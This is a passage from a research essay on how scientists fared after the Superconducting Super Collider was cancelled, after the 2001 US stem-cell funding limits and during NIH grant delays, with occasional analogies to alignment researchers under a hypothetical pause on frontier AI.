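In October 1993, the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, the largest physics project in America. It would have collided two beams of protons at about 20 times the energy of any existing machine, in an 87-kilometre ring under farmland near Waxahachie, Texas. Physicists hoped the collisions would reveal the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass. By the end, the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). The expected total cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to at least $11 billion, which was the main reason most members of Congress wanted to stop. Other countries had also contributed little, the Cold War rivalry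 that once helped to justify such machines was over, and many new members wanted to cut the deficit.

The cancellation ended one project, but the government still funded other accelerators. What happened to physicists depended mostly on who paid their salaries. Those employed by the Super Collider's laboratory all lost their jobs, and perhaps half of them left the field. More had worked on the project from universities and other laboratories, and most of them kept their posts and moved to other experiments.

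### How the laboratory emptied

The laboratory had about 2,100 employees, whose salaries cost more than $12 million a month. Most of them suddenly had little to do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Picking Up the Pieces Of the Super Collider* described an electrical engineer who had time for an extra hand of bridge at lunch and would soon start archiving drawings of the cancelled machine. Between Thanksgiving and Christmas, the laboratory sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 people.

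Congress had provided $640 million for an orderly shutdown. The terms allowed up to 90 days' pay from the date of the notice (American Institute of Physics, *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC*, 1993). Fred Gilman, who ran the laboratory's physics research division, recalls in a 2020 oral history (American Institute of Physics, *Fred Gilman*) that the Department of Energy at first planned very little severance pay. John Peoples, who had agreed to manage the shutdown while directing Fermilab, the national accelerator laboratory near Chicago, refused to go ahead until the department offered better severance.

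Peoples also said he would hire 18 of the 150 high-energy physicists for Fermilab, where 120 people were about to retire or leave. Fermilab had room for only 12% of them, even though it was the obvious place for them to go and Peoples, its director, knew their situation well.

The physicists left more gradually than the notices suggest. Gilman spent the next year and a half helping people find jobs, and tried to send notices first to those who had one lined up. Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) reports that the last of the laboratory's 190 PhD physicists left in mid-June 1995, 20 months after the vote. That was apparently Gilman, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. But John McGill, an accelerator physicist, was still shutting down the laboratory's computers that summer, so "last" seems to mean the last person employed as a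 physicist.

Physics Today does not explain why it counted 150 physicists in 1994 and 190 in 1995. The laboratory can't have grown after the collider was cancelled, so the two figures probably cover different groups. The smaller figure may include only high-energy physicists, who study particles, while the larger one also includes physicists who specialise in the accelerator's beams and magnets. If so, there were about 40 of these accelerator specialists.

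By either count, fewer than one in ten employees were physicists, and nobody seems to have traced the rest. Gilman remembers administrators and a safety officer who had moved to Dallas from far away and had no prospect of another job. Many of the engineers had come from the defence industry, which was shrinking as the Cold War ended (Riordan, 2016, *A bridge too far*), so the cancellation was their second shock in a few years.

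### Did half of them leave physics?

The only estimate of how many physicists left the field seems to be one published in Science on 28 October 1994. According to a single sentence in Physics Today, it found that about half had found work outside the field. Physics Today does not give the method or specify whether "the field" means all of physics or only particle physics. A particle physicist who went to work on X-ray sources would count as having left only if it means particle physics.

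The estimate is also hard to interpret because it was made a year after the vote, when some physicists were still on the payroll. Science may have counted only those who had already left. They may have been more likely to go into industry than those who left later, because companies can hire at any time, while universities mostly recruit once a year.

Gilman, by contrast, recalls that most people in his division went to American universities or laboratories and stayed connected with particle physics, that some went to industry, and that very few failed to find a job. He was speaking 25 years after the laboratory emptied, about people he had helped to place, so he may remember the successes best. But both accounts could be roughly right. His division dealt with experiments, detectors and theory, and detector specialists could join other experiments fairly easily. The people who knew how to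 build the accelerator mostly worked elsewhere in the laboratory and had fewer places to go. A large minority of the 190, and perhaps half, probably left particle physics.

Some of the laboratory's staff would have left the field anyway. Kunz cites a report in *A fearlessly creative workforce*, based on a 2007 survey, which found that fewer than 10% of students starting graduate work in particle physics could expect a tenured academic job in a related field. The staff were further along than these students, but leaving was normal in this field. The job market was also poor before they entered it, much as it had been in the early 1970s. Kirby and Czujko (1993) wrote in *The Physics Job Market* that American universities were producing far more physics PhDs than there were positions, while defence laboratories and large companies were cutting back.

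A difference-in-differences estimate would need the rate at which physicists were leaving before 1993, and there are no good records of it. The Department of Energy did not start asking laboratories and universities where particle physicists went until 1995. Even then, some institutions counted summer students or engineers as physicists, and many lost track of people after their first job.

### The Wall Street story

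The popular account is that the physicists went into finance. Goldstein (2011), in *Note To Wall Street*, quotes a letter to the New York Times in which two researchers wrote that many of the newly unemployed physicists "found jobs on Wall Street", though the passage gives no number. They were warning against closing Fermilab's collider, and asked whether readers would prefer the nation's physicists to be designing collateralised debt obligations, the complex securities that had helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

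The careers that can be traced by name do not fit the story well:

| Physicist | Connection with the Super Collider | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fred Gilman | Head of physics research | Professor at Carnegie Mellon |
| John McGill | Accelerator physicist on the staff | Ran the computing shutdown until 1995; still hoped to do accelerator research |
| George Yost | Worked on a detector, later helped manage the library | Job ended in April 1995; taught himself programming while looking for physics work |
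| Guenakh Mitselmakher | Came from Europe in 1991 | Fermilab, then the University of Florida |
| Jim Dunlea | Detector researcher on the University of Rochester's payroll | Consultant at Fidelity Investments in Boston from February 1994 |
| Jorge Lopez | Theorist who had hoped to work with the machine | Shell Oil |

Dunlea is the only one who went into finance, and he had never been on the laboratory's staff. He got there through an information systems consulting firm whose president was a former physicist. He told Physics Today that one of his problems had been getting employers to understand his past work and his skills. Lopez was working with a Fermilab experiment when it discovered a new particle in 1995, so he seems to have left physics some time after the cancellation, and a 1994 survey would have missed his departure.

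Six people are far too few to estimate a percentage from, and journalists may have picked them because their careers made good stories. But Gilman, who knew many more cases, also says that only a few went to Wall Street, though they did well there. If about 95 of the 190 physicists left the field, the few on Wall Street would have been a small share of them, with others going into computing, oil and other industries.

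The story that collider physicists went to Wall Street probably confuses them with new physics graduates. The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* reported in early 1994 that many recent physics PhDs had been forced to take jobs at Wall Street firms. They were entering a job market that was bad for several reasons, including the cancellation, and most graduate students at Harvard had not worked on the collider.

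### A plan to keep one hundred people

In January 1994 a National Research Council panel proposed bridge funding for the laboratory's most valuable specialists. A committee set up by the governor of Texas to find new uses for the site had asked the council for advice. According to AIP's *National Research Council Panel Makes Recommendations Regarding SSC* (1994), the panel based its seven-page letter on discussions with the committee and one full day of site tours and presentations. The panel's chair, Robert White, the president of the National Academy of Engineering, warned that there had been little time to analyse the options.

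The panel's most urgent advice was to keep the people who understood the magnets and the computers. It thought as few as 100 well-chosen scientists and engineers might be enough, for no more than $20 million to $30 million a year. Without them, whoever later found a use for the equipment would not know how to run it. The best staff were already leaving, and the panel thought the chance to keep a core group would last only a few months.

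That comes to $200,000 to $300,000 per person. The laboratory's average pay was only about $70,000 a year, judging by its monthly payroll, so even allowing for senior salaries, much of the money was presumably for overheads and equipment upkeep. This seems sensible, because magnet specialists would soon have lost touch with the work if they had no laboratory to do it in.

The panel suggested two uses for the site. One was to keep its magnet and refrigeration facilities for particle physics. The facilities might also help the United States negotiate if it wanted to join the next big European project. The other was to turn the site into a centre for research and education, which 150 academics at 12 Texas universities supported.

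Attempts to find a new use for the collider's Texas site failed. Gilman recalls that a federal advisory panel under Sidney Drell, the deputy director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, recommended against keeping the magnet facility, and that the rest of the Department of Energy's particle physics programme wanted the site closed completely. The department reviewed nine proposals for the site in the autumn of 1994 but noted that there was no money for any of them. The last remaining plan was a cancer treatment centre, for which $65 million had been set aside. In May 1995 the Texas legislature refused to pay the centre's running costs and ordered officials to sell the state's assets at the site. A new science education programme for Texas schools received about $2 million worth of furniture, office equipment and portable buildings.

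The cost of keeping 100 people can't have been the main obstacle. GAO reported in *Federal Research* that $735 million was available for the shutdown by March 1994, $167 million more than the Department of Energy expected to need. The surplus would have covered the panel's plan for five to eight years. But Congress had restricted its $640 million to terminating the project, so keeping a research group would probably have required new legislation. Few people with influence wanted that. Texas politicians had just lost the vote in Congress, and other physicists had reason to fear that a surviving Texas laboratory would compete with theirs for money.

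It is also unclear whether the right 100 people would have stayed. NASA's researchers in Cambridge had waited in 1970 because they hoped someone would take over their site. Nobody was likely to take over the Waxahachie site, and the specialists the panel most wanted to keep could probably find other work most easily. A year's salary with no project at the end would have appealed most to people with no other job prospects.

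### The physicists who kept their jobs

Most of the physicists who planned to use the Super Collider never worked for its laboratory. They belonged to two international collaborations. Each was designing a huge detector to record the collisions and was growing toward more than a thousand members. Universities and other national laboratories paid the American members, and kept paying them after the project was cancelled in October 1993.

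At Harvard, most of the professors involved could turn to other projects they already had. But the university lost about half a million dollars in funding for the work and laid off two engineers, The Harvard Crimson reported. A count of physicists would miss these layoffs because the engineers were support staff.

The choice of Texas also affected who was most exposed to the cancellation. After the Department of Energy picked the site in 1988, many of the senior physicists who had designed the machine returned to tenured posts elsewhere. Riordan writes that those who moved to Texas included many younger physicists without tenure. Gilman, an exception, gave up a tenured post at Stanford and says he never regretted it. Most of the risk therefore fell on physicists without tenure, and a new institute for alignment research could easily put its junior staff in the same position if its senior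 staff only visited.

For the university groups, the next big machine was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was planning to build in an existing tunnel. It would reach about a third of the Super Collider's energy. *Murdock (Gil) Gilchriese* (Zierler, 2021), an oral history, describes how one of the strongest American detector groups, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, made the change. Over a little more than a year, the group moved from its Super Collider detector to ATLAS, one of the LHC's two main detectors, while staying in Berkeley. Gilchriese, who led the group after the cancellation, says this was emotionally hard because people had put so much into the old project. But they took their methods with them, including ways of tracking particles with silicon sensors, and he thinks the American work was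 ahead of the European work at the time.

Tacit knowledge survived well in this case, probably because whole groups moved together and the new detector needed much the same skills. This was less true of accelerator builders. CERN had its own experienced accelerator team, and the American contribution to the LHC accelerator was much smaller than the Super Collider would have been.

Recruiting newcomers was harder than keeping the existing group together. The LHC did not start producing data until the end of the 2000s, so a young physicist who joined in the mid-1990s could only build equipment for it. Physicists need results to make a career, so Gilchriese's group let its postdocs also analyse data from a detector at Fermilab, where an older machine was still running. This gave them something to publish while they waited for the LHC.

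### What joining CERN cost

Up to a fifth of the physicists working at CERN were American even before the cancellation. Visitors had traditionally helped pay for CERN's detectors, but not for the accelerators they used. The cancellation then sent what Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now* (1997) called a "flood" of mostly American physicists towards the LHC, and CERN thought it fair to ask the United States to help pay for the accelerator too.

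The two sides took four years to agree on terms. Joe Barton, the congressman for Waxahachie, threatened to block the deal because European countries had not helped save the Super Collider. In December 1997 the United States promised equipment and services worth $531 million. Physics Today's *Four Years after SSC's Demise, US Reaches Agreement on 'Unprecedented' Collaboration* (1998) reports that this was about 10% of the LHC's cost and would let about a quarter of American experimental particle physicists use the collider. American groups had started designing detectors for the LHC well before then, with no guarantee that their government would formally join.

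The $531 million did not fully make up for what the field had lost. Drell's panel had also recommended an extra $150 million to help American particle physics through the transition, but the field never received it. American physicists continued their research, but on a smaller scale than they had expected.

CERN could not have employed many of the American physicists. It was cutting salaries to pay for the LHC and planned to reduce its staff by 30% over ten years. The Americans were welcome partly because they brought their own salaries and equipment.

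### The Russians at Waxahachie

The physicists from the former Soviet Union had much less to fall back on than the Americans, who could at least look for other jobs in their own country. About two dozen Russians had moved to Waxahachie, and several hundred physicists from across the former Soviet Union had put years of work into the project, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future* (1993). One of them, Vladimir Glebov, said he had come because good science had become impossible in Russia.

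Some people had also seen the collider as a way to give weapons scientists work, as the ISTC would soon try to do. The leader of Belarus wrote to Vice President Al Gore that the collider could employ people who had worked on the Soviet nuclear programme.

Mitselmakher's later career is the easiest to follow. He had left a well-paid job in Europe and brought his wife and two children to Texas. In 1994 he moved to Fermilab to work on CMS, the LHC's other main detector, and the next year he also became a professor at the University of Florida. The university's *The CMS Experiment* lists him among the professors in its CMS group. His career shows that a second move within America was possible, at least for an established physicist. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the others stayed in the United States, went home or left physics.

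Russia later joined the LHC too. Physicists at Russian institutes who had worked on the Super Collider could in principle have switched to the LHC without relocating, as the Berkeley group did, but they would have needed someone to pay them in the meantime.

### Working for a foreign project from home

Before the final vote, some leading early- and mid-career physicists were considering a move to CERN or other foreign laboratories, according to The Scientist's *Erosion Of Congressional Support For Supercollider Frustrates, Angers Nation's High-Energy Physicists*. The number who moved permanently is unknown, but the LHC reduced the need to emigrate. A Berkeley physicist who worked on ATLAS, for example, kept the same employer and might travel to Geneva for a few weeks at a time, which emigration statistics would not show.

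The United States did lose influence, however, because Europeans now ran the leading project and had the final say over how to build it. Riordan writes that the cancellation ended more than four decades of American leadership in the field. When the United States signed the agreement, CERN's director general, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, said that the location of such machines was "increasingly irrelevant", and that people might even run the LHC from a control room in America. He had an interest in saying so, but he was largely right about physicists who analysed data. It was less true for those who built accelerators, and for the staff at Waxahachie who had lost their jobs. So although the centre of the field moved abroad, "flight" does not describe what most of the university physicists did.

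Something similar could happen if one country paused frontier AI development and others carried on. Alignment researchers could stay where they were and study foreign models, if the developers gave them access and the researchers' own government allowed it. If a treaty stopped frontier development everywhere, they would have no equivalent of the LHC. Young researchers would have to get enough new results from existing models to stay in the field, as the Berkeley postdocs did from Fermilab's older collider.

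## US stem-cell scientists after the 2001 funding limits

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells (hESC research). These cells can develop into any cell type in the body, so they are useful for studying how tissues form and might one day replace damaged tissue. The field was less than three years old. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin had first isolated the cells in 1998, using a method that destroyed human embryos a few days old.

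Like the university physicists who had planned to use the Super Collider, most of these scientists kept their jobs. Their experiments stayed legal as long as someone other than the federal government paid. American research on human embryonic stem cells fell well behind expectations for about three years and then largely recovered. Few scientists seem to have left the country, but Roger Pedersen, the best known of those who did, stayed away for 17 years.

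### What federal money could pay for

Since the 1996 fiscal year, Congress has used the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to bar the US health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. Thomson therefore relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In August 2000 the Clinton administration adopted a narrow reading of the amendment. Scientists could not use federal money to derive a stem-cell line (a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory), but they could use it to study lines derived with non-federal money. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, writes that NIH planned to review the first applications on 25 April 2001 but cancelled the meeting days before, while the new Bush administration reconsidered the rules.

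Bush kept the distinction between deriving stem-cell lines and studying them, and added a cutoff date. Under NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001), a line qualified for federal funding only if its derivation had begun before the president's speech and the embryo could no longer develop into a human being.

| Work | Federal money under the 2000 guidelines | Federal money from August 2001 |
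|---|---|---|
| Deriving a new line | No | No |
| Studying a line from before the speech | Yes | Yes |
| Studying a line that someone derived later with private money | Yes | No |

The policy did not restrict what scientists did with private or state money, although a few states had bans of their own.

Whether Bush's 2001 policy was a cut depends on what it is compared with. The Clinton administration had invited applications but never made a grant, so the policy released the first federal money for hESC research. By 2005 this came to about $24 million a year, according to *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012). But scientists who had expected to study any line they could obtain saw the policy as a restriction.

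The policy also became more restrictive in practice over time. Bush had said more than 60 lines would qualify, but five years later only 21 were approved. Levine adds that scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made it harder to use discoveries in patients. Levine also reports that a study of nine of these lines found serious abnormalities as the lines aged.

### Two of everything

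NIH's *Implementation Issues for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2001) made clear that the limits covered overhead as well as grants. Overhead is the extra money a university receives with each federal grant for its buildings and administration. Even if a donor paid for a new cell line and the salary of the person studying it, that person could not simply use a microscope the laboratory had bought with an NIH grant, or work in a room that federal overhead helped to maintain. A scientist who worked on both approved and unapproved lines therefore needed two laboratories, with separate equipment and accounts.

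Arnold Kriegstein, who ran the stem-cell institute at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Capitol Weekly (*Study sees stem-cell gold rush*) that a laboratory could share facilities if it accounted for every expense. His institute decided this would be a nightmare and raised private money for new facilities. The founder of Dolby Laboratories gave $16 million.

Researchers without such donors had a harder choice. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told The Scientist for its article *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources away from his other work. AI companies could face a similar problem if a frontier pause banned certain work on the computing clusters that alignment and capabilities researchers often share.

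### How far American research fell behind

Furman and colleagues used citations to measure the damage. They counted later papers that cited any of the 16 papers a June 2001 NIH report had treated as the core of hESC research, and recorded whether each later paper's corresponding author worked in the United States. For comparison, they did the same with 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998 and were expanding quickly, but no new policy affected RNA interference. The two fields also use different techniques, so people who gave up hESC research were unlikely to move into RNA interference.

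This is a version of difference-in-differences that compares countries as well as fields. Suppose that citations to the RNA interference papers doubled both in the United States and abroad, while citations to the hESC papers doubled abroad but rose by only 20% in the United States. American hESC research would then be at 60% of its expected level, a shortfall of 40%. The actual estimates were:

| Period | American hESC output compared with the expected level |
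|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

Furman and colleagues put the loss over the whole period at 35 to 40%. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The August policy can't explain most of the fall in 2001, because papers published that year mostly reported work that had begun before the speech. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but that uncertainty would have had to affect publications within months. This is plausible for some projects, since NIH had stopped considering applications that spring. Still, a drop of half in the first year seems too large and sudden to be entirely a response to policy.

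The estimates also compare the US with other countries, some of which were expanding their stem-cell research. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) cites interviews in which researchers in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. Part of the shortfall may therefore reflect growth abroad that the American policy encouraged, rather than work that Americans stopped doing.

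Citations also cover much more than experiments with the cells. The 16 core papers each received about 32 citations a year, or roughly 500 a year in total, though some papers cited several of them. Owen-Smith and McCormick's *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (2006) identified 1,392 candidate papers on human embryonic stem cells published between November 1998 and the end of 2004, but only 132 had used or derived the cells in original research. The citation results therefore measure how much scientists built on or discussed the early discoveries, and only partly how many worked with the cells.

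American teams also published fewer papers than foreign teams in Owen-Smith and McCormick's narrower count. Of the papers from 2002 to 2004 whose journals they could rank, 32 came from American teams, 53 from foreign teams and 23 from international collaborations. The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average, so the gap in important results may have been smaller than the gap in the number of papers.

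### A study that found no overall loss

Vakili and colleagues studied a longer period and reached a different conclusion. They counted 1,847 hESC papers from 1999 to 2010 and found that scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of them. The American share of RNA interference papers was also 34%, and the share of other stem-cell papers was 31%. They argue that if the policy had seriously damaged American hESC research, the American share should have been lower there than in the other two fields. They found that the policy had no significant effect on the total.

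The two findings are compatible. Few scientists published on human embryonic stem cells before 2003, so even a large loss in the early years would hardly affect a total that runs to 2010. Vakili and colleagues themselves mention a lag in the early 2000s. The loss was probably deep but temporary, and occurred while the field was small.

Their comparison with other stem-cell research has another weakness. Blomfield and Vakili (2023), one of whom had worked on that comparison, found in *Incentivizing Effort Allocation Through Resource Allocation* that the 2001 policy also reduced American scientists' output in the kinds of stem-cell research that Bush had not restricted, especially among the ablest scientists. If both kinds of research suffered, the American shares of the two could be similar even though the policy had reduced American output in both.

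Gage's experience suggests one reason why scientists may not have moved from restricted work to the nearest permitted work and produced more of it. Raising private money and setting up a second laboratory took time that a scientist could otherwise have spent on mouse or adult stem cells. A frontier pause that restricted only some alignment research could likewise slow down the rest, especially if the senior people running the unrestricted research also had to deal with the rules.

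### Who recovered first

According to Furman and colleagues, output at the 25 leading American research universities averaged about 33% below the expected level after the 2001 limits, and output at other American institutions averaged 46% below it. The leading universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while the others had only partly recovered by 2007.

Furman and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to private money. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 it had received about $50 million from donors. But the institute made its first grants in 2005, so it can't explain a recovery that began in 2004. Earlier donations and federal grants for the approved lines may have helped. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that only 19 of the 132 papers they studied had used or derived unapproved lines, and that about two-thirds had used lines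 from Wisconsin. The approved lines were good enough for many early experiments, so once scientists knew the rules, they could apply to NIH and continue their work.

International collaboration was another way around the limits. American papers with foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001, while papers by purely American teams lagged for longer. Vakili and colleagues found that almost 30% of American hESC papers had foreign co-authors. Americans worked with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with scientists in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. A foreign partner could do experiments that an American laboratory could not pay for, and neither scientist had to move.

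Collaboration did not fully protect research on deriving new stem-cell lines, which the policy targeted most directly. Vakili and colleagues report Moon and Cho's finding that American derivation research fell by about 6% relative to other American hESC research. Derivation accounted for less than a tenth of all hESC papers, so the decline had little effect on the national total, but it still affected scientists who specialised in that work.

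### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

Pedersen, the scientist whom politicians cited most often as a victim of Bush's policy, had decided to leave before the policy existed. He ran a stem-cell laboratory at UCSF and had competed with Thomson to isolate human embryonic stem cells. According to *A refreshing change of climate* (Manier, 2007), he was also the first American to apply for federal money to study them. On 12 April 2001, NIH phoned to say it had suspended his application.

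He still had money for his stem-cell work from a University of California grant that matched a contribution from Geron, but he worried about depending on a single company. He told Vaughan (2012) that his father's sawmill had closed after its main customer went out of business. He and UCSF also stopped some privately funded embryo research on campus because nobody was sure whether federal overhead made it improper. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reported that in April he had suspended his work on deriving new stem-cell lines.

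Pedersen had already spent part of the previous autumn at the University of Cambridge in England, and had watched Parliament debate and then broaden the rules on embryo research. When he offered to help Sir Keith Peters, the head of Cambridge's clinical school, Peters suggested that he move there. Pedersen thought this was a joke until NIH called. He announced the move in July and arrived in September, taking a pay cut of about 50%.

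In Cambridge, Pedersen found talented colleagues and helped create what became the university's stem-cell institute. Few scientists followed him from the United States. A year after his arrival, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported "no stampede". By 2007 Pedersen himself was calling the movement, in Manier's words, "more of a brain trickle than a brain drain". He was also competing with Harvard and the Californian universities for American recruits.

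### Job offers and intentions

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed stem-cell scientists in September and October 2005 and other biomedical researchers the following January. He included people who worked on adult as well as embryonic stem cells. In Levine's main results, laboratory heads in stem-cell research were clearly more likely to expect a move:

| | Stem-cell scientists | Other biomedical researchers |
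|---|---|---|
| Usable replies | 365 | 1,029 |
| Response rate | 35% | 27% |
| Laboratory heads likely to leave their institution within three to four years | 34% | 21% |

In a separate article, Levine used 378 replies from the stem-cell survey to examine job offers in the previous 12 months. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes his findings. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts in other fields to have received any offer, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. Levine presumed that the 12% who had both a domestic and a foreign offer were considering whether to leave the country.

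Job offers are better evidence than vague intentions because somebody else has to make them. But they measure employers' demand, and stem-cell research was fashionable enough that its leaders would probably have received many offers even without the restrictions. Some may have sought foreign offers to improve their position at home. The surveys took place four years after Bush's speech, so they can't show how much had changed since 2001.

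The evidence on location is more convincing. All else equal, stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, and other biomedical researchers in those states showed no similar, statistically clear difference. The share of researchers who put California among the three states where they would most like to work was 42 percentage points higher for hESC scientists than for others. For Massachusetts the difference was 35 points. Levine's later paper *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) found a similar preference for permissive countries. Singapore appealed particularly to stem-cell scientists, while China appealed to American researchers in many fields, mainly those of Chinese origin.

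However, permissive rules alone were seldom enough to make scientists move. In the 2005 survey, 37% of laboratory heads named good collaborators as the most important of eight reasons to move, and only 15% named state funding. Junior researchers most often chose the prospect of a permanent post. For stem-cell professors interviewed later, who had moved abroad between 2001 and 2014 or were planning to, career prospects, research money and personal reasons mattered more than how restrictive the rules were. Funding and policy are hard to separate, though, because the American policy worked by withholding funding.

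### What authors' addresses show

Researchers have used authors' addresses in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, to track US-based scientists from 1998 to 2008. They counted a scientist as a human embryonic stem cell (hESC) researcher if the titles or abstracts of that person's papers mentioned both stem cells and human embryos, and recorded a move when later papers gave an address in a different city.

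Until 2002, human embryonic stem cell (hESC) researchers who moved went abroad about as often as other life scientists who moved. The share going abroad jumped in 2003 but soon fell, and after 2005 it was lower than that of other life scientists. The jump was not statistically significant relative to life scientists in general, though it was visible relative to stem-cell researchers who did not work with embryos. The timing fits a policy announced in August 2001, since finding a post abroad and publishing from it can easily take two years, but an uncertain rise in a single year is weak evidence of a brain drain.

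Addresses on published papers miss anyone who stopped publishing. Suppose ten people leave a group of hESC researchers. Two continue their research in Britain, five join companies that don't publish, and three become lawyers or teachers. The addresses would show only the two who moved to Britain. Scientists who switched subjects but stayed in the same city would not appear as leavers either.

People who never entered the field are missing too. Pedersen spoke of an "invisible brain drain" of young researchers who told him they had chosen less controversial subjects. He had an interest in saying so, and the counts of institutions do not support him. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that 32 of the 74 institutions that published their first hESC papers in 2003 and 2004 were American, close to the American share of all institutions in the field. But a university can enter a field with one professor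 and two students, so these counts do not show how many young scientists stayed out.

### California's $3 billion

In November 2004, Californians voted by 59% to 41% for Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow about $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. That was about $300 million a year, more than ten times what the federal government was spending on hESC research. Connecticut promised $100 million over ten years, and New Jersey, Illinois and Maryland made smaller commitments. Louisiana and South Dakota, by contrast, restricted embryo research.

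California's money arrived slowly because opponents challenged the proposition in court. The state's new institute made its first grants, worth $12.1 million, in April 2006, and announced another $151.5 million that August after a loan from the state. Scientists had started to respond before the first grants. In Levine's autumn 2005 survey, 34% of the job offers that stem-cell scientists reported were in California, compared with 11% for other researchers.

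Address records also show a response. Of the hESC researchers outside California who changed city, about 5% moved to the state in 2003 and 12% in 2006. The figure then fell back to about 7%, the normal level for life scientists. The 2006 figure was about 5 percentage points above that level, which is a better baseline than the unusually low 2003 figure. The 2003 figure was low partly because a larger share of movers went abroad, which left a smaller share to go anywhere else. After the vote, hESC researchers already in California also became less likely to leave.

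The proposition did not cause all of this movement. Capitol Weekly points out that Kriegstein had moved from Columbia University to UCSF in 2003, and California had long attracted biologists. States with strong research universities were also more likely to support hESC research, so scientists were concentrated in supportive states partly because they already lived there. But the University of Michigan's stem-cell centre lost several researchers after the state legislature passed restrictions, which suggests that policy also mattered.

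The money also increased output. In *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*, Staudt and a co-author compared California with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other states chosen to resemble California before the vote. They estimate that the money led California to produce 20% more stem-cell papers, of about the same average quality. If some of the scientists came from the comparison states, this overstates the national gain, because each move would raise California's output and lower theirs. Vakili and colleagues found that publication trends in states with and without funding were similar until about 2007 and then separated sharply, which fits the slow start of the grants.

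State money probably did more to keep hESC research in the United States than to start its recovery, which had begun in 2004. It let scientists continue their work without emigrating, which would have required a visa, a foreign funder and a new pension. In a US pause on frontier AI, states could not do the same for alignment researchers if federal law banned the work itself, but they could still fund permitted research whose usual funder had withdrawn.

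### Coming back to a different field

In March 2009 President Barack Obama lifted Bush's cutoff date, and NIH's *Implementation of Executive Order on Removing Barriers to Responsible Scientific Research* set out how the agency would write new rules. Federal money could now support research on newer lines that met ethical conditions, though the Dickey-Wicker Amendment still barred it from paying to derive them. Time's *New Rules Expand Federal Funding of Stem Cells* cited estimates that scientists had created as many as 700 lines with private money since 2001. American laboratories therefore had plenty of new lines to study, but NIH approved the first ones only that December, and lawsuits soon made the funding uncertain again.

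There is little sign that Obama's 2009 reversal of the limits brought emigrants home. Pedersen spent a sabbatical year at Stanford in 2012 but kept his post in Cambridge. He moved back to the United States in 2018, when he was in his seventies, according to Cambridge Stem Cell Institute's *Announcement of Roger Pedersen*. By 2009 he had an institute and a new marriage in England, so it no longer mattered much that his original reason for leaving was gone. Maniatis had been away from Harvard for only about four years when looser rules on recombinant DNA helped to bring him back. Two eminent scientists are too few to establish a rule, but people who have been away for a long time have more reasons to stay where they are.

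Nobody seems to have traced the less famous emigrants after 2009, though there may not have been many, since the address records suggest that few people had left. The larger question is whether scientists who had given up hESC research at home took it up again.

That question is very hard to answer because scientists found another way to make similar cells. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka, in Japan, reprogrammed specialised mouse cells to behave much like embryonic stem cells. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Targeting the good cell* describes how Thomson and dozens of other scientists raced in the summer of 2007 to do the same with human cells. They succeeded that year. Reprogrammed cells could replace embryonic ones in many experiments, and American scientists could study them with ordinary federal grants because making them did not require destroying an embryo.

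Reprogramming solved much of the funding problem more than a year before Obama lifted the limits. It also gave scientists a good reason, unrelated to Bush's policy, to leave hESC research, so low numbers of hESC papers after 2007 do not show that the policy had lasting effects. Scientists everywhere had reasons to want cells that matched a patient and did not come from embryos, so the search for an alternative was not necessarily a response to the restrictions.

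Growing human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) takes many of the same skills as growing reprogrammed cells. In a search for hESC papers, a scientist who stopped working with embryonic cells in 2003 and took up reprogrammed ones in 2008 would appear to have left for good, despite having returned to much the same work.

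## US researchers during delayed grants and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

The 2001 limits affected one kind of biomedical research, but a late grant can affect any American laboratory that depends on NIH. Economists have measured the effects of these delays more precisely than those of almost any larger shock. Their results help interpret the cuts that began in 2025, for which there is still no national count of departures.

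### When the money arrives late

The R01, NIH's most common research grant, usually lasts four or five years. The head of the laboratory can then apply to renew it, but only about 20% of these applications succeed in a given year. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues studied only grants that NIH renewed. Every laboratory in the sample therefore eventually got its money, but some got it late because Congress had not passed a budget or because reviewers had turned down the first application. About a fifth of the grants renewed between 2005 and 2018 were interrupted, meaning that more than 30 days passed between the old and new terms. The median interruption lasted 88 days.

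To follow the staff, they linked several sets of records:

- NIH's public database showed which grants had a gap.
- Payroll data from 33 research universities showed whom each laboratory had paid in the year before its grant expired, including students and technicians.
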